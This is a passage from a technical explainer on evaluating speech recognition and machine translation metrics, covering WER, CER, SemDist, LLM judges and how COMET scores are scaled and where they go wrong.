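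WER was most misleading when callers gave details such as names and codes, the speech that matters most to a bank. The average WER for this speech was 15.0%, lower than the 18.7% for other speech, but the UER was 28.6%, against 17.0%. Part of the gap in UER arises because it counts any misspelled detail as significant, but a bank can't find an account from a number with one wrong digit.

The study's main weakness is that each language had only one rater. Without a second rater, we can't tell how closely two people would agree, and so whether 0.78 is near the best possible result. The ratings also measure whether a banking agent could act on a transcript, which is a stricter test than whether a reader could follow it.

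### A lost "not" and a lost "um"

Normalisation can stop a lost "um" from counting as an error, but a lost "not" still counts no more than any other word. Semantic metrics try to give such errors more weight by comparing meanings. SemDist (semantic distance) uses a language model to turn the reference and the transcript into one embedding each, then subtracts the cosine similarity of the two embeddings from one. The score is zero when the embeddings point in the same direction, which means that the model represents both texts in the same way.

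In *InterView-C*, Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues (2026) tested whether SemDist reacts to lost negations. They took 486 lines containing a negation from transcripts of German survey interviews. From each line they deleted either the negation or another word at random, and either deletion counts as one error in WER. Deleting the negation raised SemDist (multiplied by 100) by 2.35 on average, while deleting another word raised it by 1.07. In 20% of the lines, however, deleting the negation raised SemDist less than deleting the other word. SemDist therefore improves on WER on average, but it is not a reliable way to catch a reversed answer in a survey or a medical record.

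A direct count of the important words is more reliable. Schrottenbacher and colleagues also ran nine recognisers on the interviews and checked how many number words each one got right. Three had almost the same WER but quite different results on numbers:

| Recogniser | WER | Number words recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Parakeet | 11.1% | 72.7% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 11.2% | 80.6% |
| Canary | 11.5% | 82.1% |

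Canary might well be the best of these three for a survey with many questions answered on a scale, despite its slightly higher WER. All the systems also handled short answers poorly, losing at least 13% of one-word lines, many of which were "yes", "no" or a point on a scale.

### Choosing between two transcripts: HATS and HATS-en

A rating such as "minor error" can mean different things to different people, so some researchers show people a reference and two transcripts and ask which transcript is better. HATS (Human-Assessed Transcription Side-by-side) is a dataset of these comparisons for French radio and television. According to Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2026), in *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors*, HATS has 900 references, each with two faulty transcripts and the votes of at least five people. The transcripts come from 11 recognisers with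 WERs between 13% and 31%.

A metric agrees with the voters if it gives the better score to the transcript they chose. Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models*, report these figures:

| Metric | Agreement, unanimous votes | Ties, unanimous votes | Agreement, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 63% | 23% | 49% |
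| Character error rate | 77% | 17% | 60% |
| BERTScore | 80% | 0% | 65% |
| SemDist, sentence model | 90% | 0% | 73% |

Much of WER's poor result comes from ties. When the vote was unanimous, WER gave the better score to the transcript the voters rejected in only 14% of cases, but it scored both transcripts the same in 23%. Excluding ties, WER agreed with the voters 82% of the time and the character error rate (CER) 93%. By that measure, CER looks as good as SemDist, although the tied pairs may have been harder to judge.

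CER produces fewer ties because it gives partial credit for nearly correct words. If the reference is "the patient was discharged", then "the patients was discharged" and "the passion was discharged" both have a WER of 25%. Their CERs are 4% and 15%, and most readers would also consider the second error worse.

Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *RETHINKING HUMAN-ALIGNED EVALUATION*, repeated the experiment in English. Their dataset, HATS-en, has 1,000 pairs of audiobook transcripts from four recognisers. The 119 annotators chose the transcript that better preserved the meaning, read more fluently and was easier to understand. They could not choose a tie and did not hear the audio.

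WER agreed with the annotators least of all the metrics, at 75.47%, while CER reached 86.28%. The best version of BERTScore beat WER but not CER. The best version of SemDist scored slightly higher than CER, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Sharma and colleagues also tried many combinations of language model, layer and averaging method, and picking the best SemDist version after seeing the results inflates its score. They recommend reporting CER by default, with a semantic metric as a second check.

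These agreement figures cover only the 48% of pairs on which the annotators were unanimous. Overall agreement between annotators was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa (for more than two raters) of 0.31. Many of the other pairs probably had no clearly better transcript, so a metric could not have done well on them. The audiobook recordings were also easy to recognise, with WERs of only 3% to 8%. CER might do less well on conversations, where whole words and phrases go missing.

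CER is no better than WER at detecting a change of meaning. If someone says "I can't attend", the transcripts "I can attend" and "I cannot attend" score the same on both measures, although only the first changes the meaning. Each has one wrong word out of three and two wrong characters out of 14. Expanding contractions before scoring would help with this example, but not when "not" is transcribed as "now", which is a single wrong character.

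### LLMs as judges of transcripts

An LLM can compare two transcripts and choose the better one. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues tested this on HATS in April 2026. They gave each model the reference, the two transcripts and one worked example, and asked it to explain its reasoning before choosing. When the human voters were unanimous, GPT-4.1 chose the same transcript 94% of the time, and Qwen3.5-35B, whose weights are public, did so 92% of the time. Across all votes, including split ones, GPT-4.1 agreed with the voters 79% of the time, compared with 73% for SemDist and 49% for WER.

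Small models were much worse. Qwen3-0.6B scored 50%, the same as guessing, and Qwen3-1.7B scored 59%. Size was not the only factor, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 80% and the much larger gemma3-27b only 72%. An evaluator therefore has to test a judge against human votes before using it, and a good result in French may not carry over to another language.

Choosing between two transcripts also doesn't show whether either is good enough to use. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues therefore had an LLM label single transcripts as identical, useful, bad or incomprehensible. They checked these labels against SemDist rather than human labels, so the test mainly shows that two automatic methods agree. Li and Ray's comparison with native speakers is better evidence that LLMs can judge single transcripts.

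Language models can also supply the embeddings for SemDist, but a model that judges well doesn't necessarily produce good embeddings. As a judge, Qwen3.5-27B agreed with unanimous voters 91% of the time. As the basis for SemDist, it scored 59% when the researchers used the last token's embedding and 77% when they averaged the embeddings of all the tokens. Models trained to produce embeddings did better, at up to 89%. A SemDist score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator names the model and explains how the embedding was computed.

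### Minimum edit distance

Even a semantic score that agrees well with people is hard to explain. Unlike a WER, a SemDist of 0.03 doesn't correspond to any number of errors. In their May 2026 paper describing HATS, Bañeras-Roux and colleagues propose the minimum edit distance (minED), the smallest number of errors someone would have to fix before the transcript's semantic score is acceptable.

Suppose the reference is "she did not book a room" and the transcript is "um she did book the room". The transcript has three errors: an extra "um", a missing "not", and "the" in place of "a". The software first checks whether the uncorrected transcript's SemDist is below a chosen threshold. If so, the score is 0. Otherwise it tries fixing each error on its own, then each pair, then all three. If restoring "not" alone is enough, the score is 1, and the software has also identified the critical error.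 Across many transcripts, correcting nouns, proper nouns and verbs improved SemDist most, while correcting pronouns and conjunctions did little.

The method gives up most of SemDist's advantage, however. These are the figures for unanimous votes in HATS, where the paper's baselines differ slightly from those above:

| Measure | Agreement with voters |
|---|---|
| SemDist | 88.8% |
| WER | 62.5% |
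| minED, counting words | 67.9% |
| CER | 74.8% |
| minED, counting characters | 79.4% |

This is probably because whole numbers of corrections bring back the ties that SemDist avoids. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues conclude that people care more about how serious errors are than how many there are. Even the small gains over WER and CER may be overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best agreement on HATS itself. With a threshold of 0.4, agreement for the word version fell to 30.9%, because nearly every transcript counted as acceptable.

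The calculation can also be slow. A transcript with n errors has 2ⁿ possible combinations of corrections, which is 32 for five errors and more than a million for 20. Correcting one error at a time can make a transcript worse. If the reference has "state-of-the-art" as one word and the transcript has "state of the art", fixing only the substitution gives "state-of-the-art of the art". minED also misses errors that its underlying metric misses. If a missing "not" barely changes SemDist, the transcript may pass with a minED of 0.

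### The case for WER

Despite these results, WER is still the standard. It is free to compute, needs no model, and always gives the same score for the same texts and settings. Anyone can list the individual errors behind a score and check them. An LLM judge costs money, and its developer may retire it. GPT-6 Astra changed only 0.3% of its verdicts between runs in Li and Ray's tests, so random variation is a smaller concern than a change of model.

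WER is also better at comparing systems than the results on single transcripts might suggest. Schrottenbacher and colleagues found that CER and SemDist ranked their recognisers in largely the same order as WER did. The ranking is less certain when scores are close. In HATS-en, one recogniser had the lowest WER (3.10% against 3.28%), but another had the lowest CER (0.97% against 1.26%).

Most of these advantages also apply to CER, which matches readers' judgments more closely, so there is little reason not to report both. WER is also less appealing when it depends on an LLM normaliser. Its best kappa in mu-bench came after GPT-6 Astra rewrote the text, which cost more than four times as much as asking the same model for a verdict.

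### How far careful transcribers differ

All of these metrics treat the reference as correct, but careful transcribers often disagree about what to write. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) cites measurements by the Linguistic Data Consortium, which found that very careful transcripts of the same telephone conversations differed from one another by 4.1% to 4.5%, and quick ones by 9.6%. The consortium attributed 95% of the differences between careful transcripts to judgement calls, such as how to write contractions, hesitations and rapid speech. *Transcription Methods for Consistency, Volume and Efficiency* (Glenn, Strassel and colleagues, 2010) reports that transcribers generally agree more on planned speech than on spontaneous speech, so the figures for a prepared lecture should be lower.

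This disagreement complicated one of the best-known claims in speech recognition. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) compared Microsoft's recogniser with professional transcribers on two sets of telephone calls, Switchboard and CallHome. Following their normal routine, one transcriber wrote each transcript and a second corrected it. Stolcke and Droppo recount that the transcribers had WERs of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, while the recogniser had 5.8% and 11.0%. IBM then repeated the human test with three transcribers and a fourth person checking their work. Its best transcriber had WERs of 5.1% and 6.8%, both lower than the recogniser's. Choosing the best transcriber after scoring favoured the humans, but the test showed that "human parity" depended on how much effort the transcribers made.

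The style of the reference transcript can affect WER more than the recogniser's errors do. *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues, 2024) used two human transcripts of the same 16 hours of podcasts. One was verbatim, with every stutter and filler word, and the other was lightly edited for readability. OpenAI's recogniser had a WER of 11.21% against the verbatim version and 9.62% against the edited one. When the scoring software accepted either version at each point where they differed, the WER fell to 5.45%.

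Allowing a choice of references can only lower the WER, so part of that fall was automatic. But the WER was even lower, at 4.43%, on the passages where the two transcripts agreed, which suggests that about half of the original errors were differences of style. Applying rules to remove fillers, repeated words and spelling differences lowered the verbatim WER only to 9.23%.

The style of the reference transcripts also affected the ranking. McNamara and colleagues, who work for the transcription company Rev, tested a version of its recogniser that writes edited transcripts. Its word error rate was higher than OpenAI's against verbatim references (12.47% versus 11.21%) but lower against edited ones (7.06% versus 9.62%). Rev also produced the references, which probably helped its own recogniser.

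Some reference transcripts are wrong. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) looked for errors in VoxPopuli, a widely used speech dataset, by running several accurate recognisers and noting where they all contradicted the reference in the same way. It flagged 1,113 errors in the references for 745 test clips. In these places, word error rate penalises a recogniser that transcribes the speaker correctly and rewards one that has learned the dataset's mistakes. The study therefore measures how often a model reproduces the faulty reference instead of the correct words.

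Correcting a machine transcript is quicker than writing one from scratch, but it biases the reference towards the recogniser that produced the transcript. Schrottenbacher and colleagues made their references by correcting output from CrisperWhisper. One annotator changed 12.2% of the words and another only 4.7%, apparently because the second missed more mistakes. In 418 places, the finished reference matched only CrisperWhisper, while most other recognisers agreed on a different word. Those places make up 0.73% of the reference, which is more than the 0.6-point WER gap between CrisperWhisper and the next best system, so the researchers declined to rank the two. MCIF's references also began as a recogniser's output, which may give that recogniser a similar advantage.

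## COMET: how the score is learned, and why some versions go below zero

Because COMET learns to predict human ratings, its score scale depends on how developers processed those ratings before training. Some versions give negative scores to good translations.

### From three sentences to one number

The basic design comes from *COMET*, a 2020 paper by Rei, Stewart and colleagues. The design's encoder, the part that turns text into numbers, is XLM-RoBERTa, a language model from Meta that covers about 100 languages.

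COMET encodes the source, the output and the reference separately. Each encoder layer produces an embedding for every token. Different layers capture different information, so COMET takes a weighted average of the layers, with weights learned in training. It then averages over the tokens to get one list of numbers for each text.

COMET next combines the lists so that their similarities and differences stand out. Suppose each list had only two numbers: 0.6 and 0.3 for the source, 0.8 and 0.1 for the output, and 0.7 and 0.5 for the reference.

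| Part of the combined list | Values |
|---|---|
| Output | 0.8, 0.1 |
| Reference | 0.7, 0.5 |
| Output × reference | 0.56, 0.05 |
| Output × source | 0.48, 0.03 |
| Difference between output and reference | 0.1, 0.4 |
| Difference between output and source | 0.2, 0.2 |

The combined list has 12 numbers here. With the large version of XLM-RoBERTa, which uses 1,024 numbers per sentence, it has 6,144.

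COMET uses the source only by comparing it with the output. Rei and colleagues tried adding the source's embedding as a separate input, but this helped in only 8 of 18 language pairs, and in those pairs it raised Kendall's tau by an average of 0.0009. They point out that the encoder's embeddings aren't well aligned across languages, which makes the reference a better guide than the source.

Finally, a small neural network called the regressor turns the combined list into one number. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average squared difference between this number and the human score for the same translation. At first only the regressor changes. The encoder later changes too, but more slowly, so that it doesn't lose what it learned in pre-training.

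Most of COMET's knowledge of language comes from that pre-training, so it can learn from few ratings. One of the 2020 models was trained on only 12,000 rated translations of customer support messages. On news translations from 2019, it still agreed with human preferences better than BLEU did in all eight language pairs tested with English as the source.

The same network can learn different scales. Rei and colleagues trained another version on the edit rate, which is similar to WER and measures how much a human editor had to change, so its raw prediction is low for a good translation. A third version learned from pairs of better and worse translations. It calculates a distance d from the output to the source and reference and converts it to 1/(1 + d), which always lies between 0 and 1. A regressor's score has no such limits unless a developer adds them, so it can fall below zero.

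### CometKiwi: scoring without a reference

CometKiwi is a version of COMET for quality estimation (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022). It joins the source and the translation into one text before encoding them, so the encoder can relate individual words in one to words in the other. The original COMET encodes each sentence separately and compares only the resulting sentence embeddings. In CometKiwi, a special token at the start of the text collects information about the pair, and a two-layer network converts that token's embedding into a score. Some versions also label each word of the translation as "OK" or "BAD".

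The team still used references as extra material in the first stage of training, which covered 657,000 rated translations in 24 language pairs. It then continued training with only sources and outputs.

CometKiwi works much better for some language pairs than others. In the team's tests, its ranking of translations correlated with the human ranking at 0.87 for Romanian to English but only 0.38 for English to Japanese. Those figures come from a combination of six models, while the version most people download is a single model. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) reports gains of up to 10 points in correlation from later models, the largest of which has 10.7 billion parameters.

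### xCOMET: marking the errors

A translator can't tell from a score of 0.72 what to fix, so *xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) is trained to mark errors as well as give a score. It labels every token of the translation as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. Neighbouring error tokens form a span, which takes the most severe label among them.

xCOMET then calculates a score from the spans, using the usual MQM points for minor and major errors (1 and 5) and 10 points for a critical error:

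score from spans = (25 − error points) / 25

The score is zero at 25 points or more. In the earlier example, where "Non parliamo italiano" became "I don't speak Spanish!", the rater found two major errors and one minor error. If xCOMET marked the same spans, the total would be 11 points and the score would be (25 − 11)/25 = 0.56.

The score from the spans is only part of the final score. xCOMET also predicts an overall rating three times, once from the source alone, once from the reference alone and once from both. The source-only prediction has a weight of 1/9, the other two have 1/3 each, and the span score has 2/9. If the three predictions for the Italian example were 0.50, 0.40 and 0.45, the final score would be 0.46. Without a reference, xCOMET can still work from the source alone.

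The formula does not adjust for segment length. Five major errors reduce the span-based score to zero whether they occur in one sentence or across a long paragraph, so longer segments tend to lose more points.

The marked spans are useful hints but not a reliable list of errors. The larger xCOMET model had an F1 score of 0.28 against spans marked by human experts, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4, the best language model in the 2023 comparison, had 0.26. The severity ratings can also be doubtful, as an example on the GitHub page for *COMET*, developed by the translation company Unbabel, shows. A Portuguese customer asks whether something can be delivered within 10 to 15 minutes, and the translation reads "Can you send it for 10 to 15 minutes?" xCOMET marks "you send it for" as a minor error and gives the translation 0.96, even though the translation changes a question about delivery time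 into one about duration.

### Why a score can be negative

COMET's main models learned from direct assessment ratings, which run from 0 to 100. Some raters are stricter than others, so developers usually convert each rating to a z-score:

z = (rating − the rater's average) / the rater's standard deviation

A rater with an average of 75 and a standard deviation of 15 who gives a translation 60 contributes (60 − 75)/15 = −1. The same 60 from a stricter rater is a positive score:

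| Rater's average | Standard deviation | z-score for 0 | z-score for 60 | z-score for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 15 | −5.0 | −1.0 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 20 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Each rater's z-scores average zero, so a model trained on them gives about zero to a translation of average quality. A negative score means the model predicts a below-average rating, not necessarily that the translation failed. The scale has no fixed minimum or maximum, since a perfect 100 becomes 1.7 for one rater and 2.5 for another.

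The conversion removes differences in how strictly people rate, but it also removes real differences in the quality of the translations they rated. Someone who sees only excellent translations might have an average of 92 and a standard deviation of 4. A rating of 88 from this person becomes −1, the same as the 60 above.

Because the zero point depends on the raters, percentage changes in the score are also meaningless. An improvement from 0.05 to 0.10 is a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, not a doubling of quality.

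### Marie's rescoring of WMT22

*An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task* (Marie, 2022) reports COMET scores, multiplied by 100, for 185 systems in 21 translation directions at the 2022 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT22). With wmt20-comet-da, the default model at the time, the scores ran from −152.7 for a system translating Livonian into English to 104.9 for one translating Ukrainian into Czech. Divided by 100 and read as z-scores, these are about 1.5 standard deviations below average and 1 above.

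The lowest score probably did reflect poor translation, because Livonian has very little training data and even the best systems' output was also far from the reference according to BLEU and chrF. Scores from a newer model, wmt21-comet-da, are harder to explain by translation quality. It gave negative scores to every system for Chinese to English, one of the best-resourced language pairs, and only 1.1 to the best Japanese-to-English system. Marie concluded that absolute COMET scores are uninformative and that an excellent translation can have a negative score.

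Marie rescored the systems with five COMET models, and apart from wmt20-comet-da, none gave any system more than 15.9. Z-scores explain why a score can be negative, but not why the scores fell in such a narrow range, and Marie doesn't offer a reason. The five models still ranked the systems in similar orders, with the reference-free models differing most. Two systems can therefore be compared even when a score is negative, provided that the same model scores both on the same test set.

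### Moving to a scale from 0 to 1

Unbabel (2023) made wmt22-comet-da the default model in March 2023 and said that the model's scores were kept between 0 and 1 to make them easier to interpret. According to Unbabel's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a score near 1 means high quality and a score near 0 means a translation no better than random chance. The company attributes the new range to a new training approach but doesn't give the formula there.

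COMTAIL, a metric for 13 Indian languages, uses such a conversion. For *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages*, Ahsan, Mujadia and colleagues (2025) collected about a million ratings from 275 people. They removed raters who scored repeated items inconsistently and most of those who couldn't tell good translations from bad ones, then converted the remaining ratings to z-scores.

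To fix the bottom of the scale, they took all the translations that every rater had given a 1 and averaged their z-scores. For the top, they did the same with translations that every rater had given 100. They then applied this formula:

scaled score = (z − bottom) / (top − bottom)

Any result below 0 became 0, and any result above 1 became 1. If the bottom were −2.4 and the top 1.1 (invented figures), the conversion would look like this:

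| z-score | Result of the formula | Final training target |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | −0.17 | 0 |
| −1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1.5 | 1.11 | 1 |

With these figures, an average translation gets 0.69, not 0.5, because the average rating is closer to perfect than to worthless. If the 2022 models used a similar conversion, this would help explain why their scores for competent systems tend to cluster near the top. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that one commercial system scored between 0.80 and 0.86 with wmt22-comet-da in all four language directions they tested. The bottom of the scale is less well calibrated, since even empty outputs averaged more than 0.3.

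The clipping also removes information about how far a z-score exceeds the top of the scale. The top is an average, so some translations that every rater considered perfect have z-scores above it. These scores, and any others above the average, all become exactly 1.

Guerreiro and colleagues had used the same method for xCOMET, except that they set the bottom of the scale from unanimous ratings of 0. They credit the method to an earlier metric, BLEURT-20. But scores that range from 0 to 1 aren't always on the same scale. When Ahsan and colleagues added older ratings from WMT, they used standard min-max scaling, which turns the lowest value in the data into 0 and the highest into 1. If those values were −6 and 3, a translation one standard deviation above average would get 0.78 instead of the 0.97 in the table.

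### The same score in two languages

Rescaling doesn't make scores comparable between languages either. Zouhar and colleagues averaged the human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each translation direction in the WMT data. The averages ranged from 0.51 (German to Czech) to 0.91 (Hindi to Bengali). The systems in some directions may have been better, but a model trained on all the ratings can learn to give high scores to one direction and low scores to another.

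To test this, the researchers trained several versions of COMET, leaving out either the best or the worst quarter of the translations for one direction. They then scored the same set of test translations with each version:

| Training data | English to German | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| Without the worst German translations | 0.790 | 0.770 |
| Without the best German translations | 0.765 | 0.764 |
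| Without the worst Chinese translations | 0.783 | 0.789 |
| Without the best Chinese translations | 0.772 | 0.751 |

The score for Chinese varied by almost four points on a 100-point scale, even though the translations didn't change. Removing Chinese translations from the training data also changed the score for German. So a system that scores 0.80 into German and 0.77 into Chinese isn't necessarily better at German.

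### Whether the software enforces the range

A model's scores can stay between 0 and 1 because the software limits them to that range, or because the model learned the range from its training data. Unbabel's *Source code for comet.models.estimators.estimator_base* shows that an early version of COMET applied a sigmoid by default as its last step. A sigmoid is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Developers could turn it off for regression labelled "unbounded" in the code, and the function that returned the scores did not clip them. Marie's highest and lowest scores are 1.049 and −1.527 before multiplication, so wmt20-comet-da can't have used the sigmoid.

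Unbabel attributes the 0-to-1 range of the 2022 models to training. Training targets between 0 and 1 make predictions outside that range unlikely but still possible, so an excellent translation could score 1.01. Only a sigmoid or a clipping step guarantees the range, so anyone who needs a strict limit should check the particular model's settings or clip the scores themselves. A small overshoot is harmless, but a score of −0.4 most likely means that someone used an older model.

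MetricX, a learned metric from Google, gives better translations lower scores, the opposite of COMET. It predicts a total of error points in the style of MQM, so 0 is the best score, 25 is the worst, and a fall from 3.0 to 2.5 is an improvement. The MetricX-23 code in mbrs, a software library for choosing between candidate translations, changes any prediction below 0 to 0 and any above 25 to 25. Anyone comparing MetricX with COMET has to reverse one of the scales first, or close agreement between the two will look like a strong negative correlation.

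### Versions in use in 2026

The models from 2022 and 2023 are still the standard ones. Unbabel's GitHub page recommends these, and suggests wmt20-comet-da only for comparison with papers published before 2022:

| Model | Compares the output with | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| wmt20-comet-da | Source and reference | No fixed limits, average near 0 |
| wmt22-comet-da (default) | Source and reference | 0 to 1 |
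| wmt22-cometkiwi-da | Source | 0 to 1 |
| XCOMET-XL and XCOMET-XXL | Source, reference or both | 0 to 1, with error spans |

The reference-free models now often serve as a baseline for LLM judges. For example, *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) built a judge from GPT-5.4 for the 2026 Conference on Machine Translation and discarded any prompt that did no better than the 2022 CometKiwi or xCOMET-XL.

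Unbabel's FAQ still recommends a 2020 model for scoring without a reference, while its GitHub page recommends CometKiwi. The name "COMET-22" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. *COMET-22* (Rei, de Souza and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a combination of two models, one trained on direct assessment and the other on MQM. Guerreiro and colleagues use it for only the first model, wmt22-comet-da.

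## Translations that COMET scores wrongly

COMET was trained on ratings of genuine attempts at translation, so its training data included few examples of how to score a blank line or a text in the wrong language. In 2024, Zouhar and colleagues tested how wmt22-comet-da and the 2022 CometKiwi score such outputs.

### Empty outputs

The test compared a commercial system's translations with three kinds of worthless output. These are the wmt22-comet-da scores:

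| Output | English to German | English to Chinese | German to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real translation | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.855 | 0.803 |
| Nothing | 0.335 | 0.392 | 0.353 | 0.374 |
| Fluent, unrelated sentence | 0.373 | 0.434 | 0.334 | 0.350 |
| Unrelated sentence, words shuffled | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.264 | 0.347 |

A human rater would give an empty translation 0, because it conveys none of the meaning. For translations into English, COMET scored an empty translation higher than a fluent but unrelated sentence. A COMET score of 0.35 therefore doesn't mean that a translation is a third of the way to perfect.

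COMET's scores for empty outputs hide failures in an average. If the English-to-German system had left 10% of its outputs blank, its average would have fallen from 0.837 to about 0.787, or to 0.753 if the blanks had been scored as zero. Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the scores of empty outputs to zero before averaging, and also running a string metric such as chrF, which scores them as zero.

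A few real translations scored lower than an empty line did for the same source. With CometKiwi, this happened to 8 of 550 German-to-English translations, the highest rate in the test. The score of an empty line also varied with the source sentence, so COMET must have learned that translations of some sources tend to get low ratings.

### The wrong language

Zouhar and colleagues also swapped the system's Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese translations of the same English texts:

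| Output | Russian requested | Ukrainian requested | Chinese requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
| Russian | – | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Ukrainian | 0.797 | – | 0.644 |
| Chinese | 0.536 | 0.540 | – |
| Unrelated sentence in the correct language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |

Someone who asked for Russian and got Ukrainian would probably consider the translation a failure, but its score fell by less than six points on a 100-point scale. Multilingual encoders tend to give similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings, especially in related languages, and COMET doesn't check which language the user wanted. CometKiwi has even less information because it doesn't use a reference translation.

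The problem has since appeared outside deliberate tests. For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) generated up to 26 machine translations of each of 3,277 documents from WMT26, the 2026 Conference on Machine Translation. They selected one translation per document by combining the rankings of CometKiwi-XL and a reference-free version of MetricX. A language identifier flagged 154 of the selected translations as being in the wrong language, but in nine of these it had mistaken Indonesian for Malay.

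Most of the errors involved languages with little training data. For 54 of 198 Kazakh documents, the winning translation was in another language, nearly always Russian. For Belarusian, 50 winning translations were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. Similarity between languages can't be the whole explanation, because Kazakh isn't related to Russian. The same error occurred with MetricX on its own, so it isn't specific to COMET.

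Choosing the leading candidate that agreed best with the others still left 87 flagged documents, because several candidates in the same wrong language can agree with one another. Adding a penalty for the wrong language left none. Kanojia and colleagues expressed each candidate's quality score in standard deviations from the average for its document, then subtracted three times the identifier's confidence that the language was wrong. A translation identified as Russian with 90% confidence, for example, lost 2.7 standard deviations. The penalty worsened the average MetricX score by only about 0.05 on its 25-point scale.

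Zouhar and colleagues recommend giving wrong-language outputs a zero when scoring a system. This is reasonable when the language identifier is reliable, but the Indonesian example shows that someone should check the flagged outputs when two languages are close. Very short outputs, such as a name or "OK", also need care because they may fit several languages.

### Biases learned from the ratings

COMET learns which languages tend to get high ratings, and it can also learn to associate ratings with an irrelevant detail. To show this, Zouhar and colleagues trained a version of COMET with the year of each WMT competition written before the translation, as in "2020 Fire prevented from spreading". Average human ratings had risen from 0.721 in 2019 to 0.749 in 2021.

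They then put the same year in front of every translation in a test set and repeated this with other years. The average score was 0.737 with "2019", 0.744 with "2020" and 0.749 with "2021". Changing the year from "2019" to "2021" therefore raised the score by 1.2 points on a 100-point scale, although the translations themselves were the same. Later years did not raise it further, since "2022", "2023" and "2025" all gave 0.747 and "2024" gave 0.739. The researchers' suggestion that the model also predicted further improvement in later years therefore seems doubtful.

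Real translations don't have such tags, but their subject or style could have the same effect. If medical texts had low ratings in the training data, COMET might give a good medical translation a lower score because of its vocabulary. This is hard to correct because nobody knows which features a model has learned. Comparing systems only on the same texts avoids most of the problem.

The style of the reference also affects COMET scores. Translations often have a slightly unnatural style called translationese. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced the usual English-to-German references with heavily paraphrased ones, COMET scores dropped sharply but the ranking of systems hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.98. Paraphrasing the outputs of ten systems with GPT-4o had a larger effect on rankings, particularly CometKiwi's. They didn't check whether the paraphrases were as good as the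 originals, so some of the ranking changes may have been justified.

### Scripts in Indian languages

A translation's COMET score can also depend on the script it is written in. Salvin and Hingmire (2026), in *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, took 1,400 human-rated translations from English into each of five Indian languages and converted the translations and references into Latin letters. The content stayed the same, so they kept the original human ratings. They used Spearman's correlation to measure how well COMET's ranking of the translations matched the human ranking.

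| Language | COMET, native script | COMET, Latin script | Agreement, native script | Agreement, Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 85.7 | 70.6 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Tamil | 84.9 | 77.7 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Malayalam | 84.1 | 70.1 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Marathi | 71.9 | 72.9 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Hindi | 71.8 | 68.3 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

The human raters gave one Malayalam translation full marks, but its score fell from 94.4 to 56.2. The average score for Marathi rose slightly, but only because poor translations gained points. Translations with the most severe errors gained 2.6 points on average, while those with the mildest errors lost 3.7.

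Salvin and Hingmire blame the tokeniser, which splits text into pieces before the encoder processes it. Writing Tamil in Latin letters raised the number of pieces per word by 78% and cut the information in each piece by 68%. This plausibly explains the poor results on romanised text, which people write online.

The evidence that COMET scores the native scripts unfairly is weaker. The paper's headline figure, that script explains 22.9% of the variance in native-script scores, comes from comparing Hindi and Marathi, which share the Devanagari script, with the other three languages. But the two groups also differ in language and possibly in translation quality. Romanisation cut the gap between Gujarati and Hindi from 14 points to 2, mainly because Gujarati's score fell sharply. In native script, Gujarati had the most pieces per word and also the highest COMET score, the opposite of what the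 tokeniser explanation predicts.

The researchers divide the damage into two parts. One is a difference in scale, which they remove with a method called COMET-QN:

new score = Q(rank / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of translations in one language and script, rank is a translation's position counting up from the lowest score, and Q gives the score at the corresponding position among all the native-script scores. The romanised Gujarati translation with the middle score in its group therefore gets the middle native-script score. Across all languages and scripts together, this adjustment raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.300 to 0.399.

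COMET also became worse at telling good translations from bad ones within each language. COMET-QN can't repair this, and neither can any other rescaling that keeps the translations in a group in the same order. Salvin and Hingmire trained a separate model that also used the measures of token count and information. It recovered an average of 17% of the lost agreement but made the results for Marathi worse.

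COMET-QN also assumes that the translations in every group are equally good. If a system translates better into Malayalam than into Hindi, the method erases the difference. It is useful for putting translations from several languages into one list, but not for finding which language a system translates into best.

### Slang on social media

In Chinese internet slang, the word for "metre" can mean "money". A literal translation of one post reads "Teacher, how many meters of this did you buy?", when the writer was asking how much something cost. xCOMET gave it 0.880. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations*, report that such mistakes are common enough to turn the usual relationship between score and quality upside down:

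| Severity of errors | Human score (0 to 3) | CometKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 0.532 | 0.568 |
| Minor | 1.82 | 0.611 | 0.765 |
| Moderate | 1.19 | 0.603 | 0.764 |
| Severe | 0.29 | 0.569 | 0.743 |

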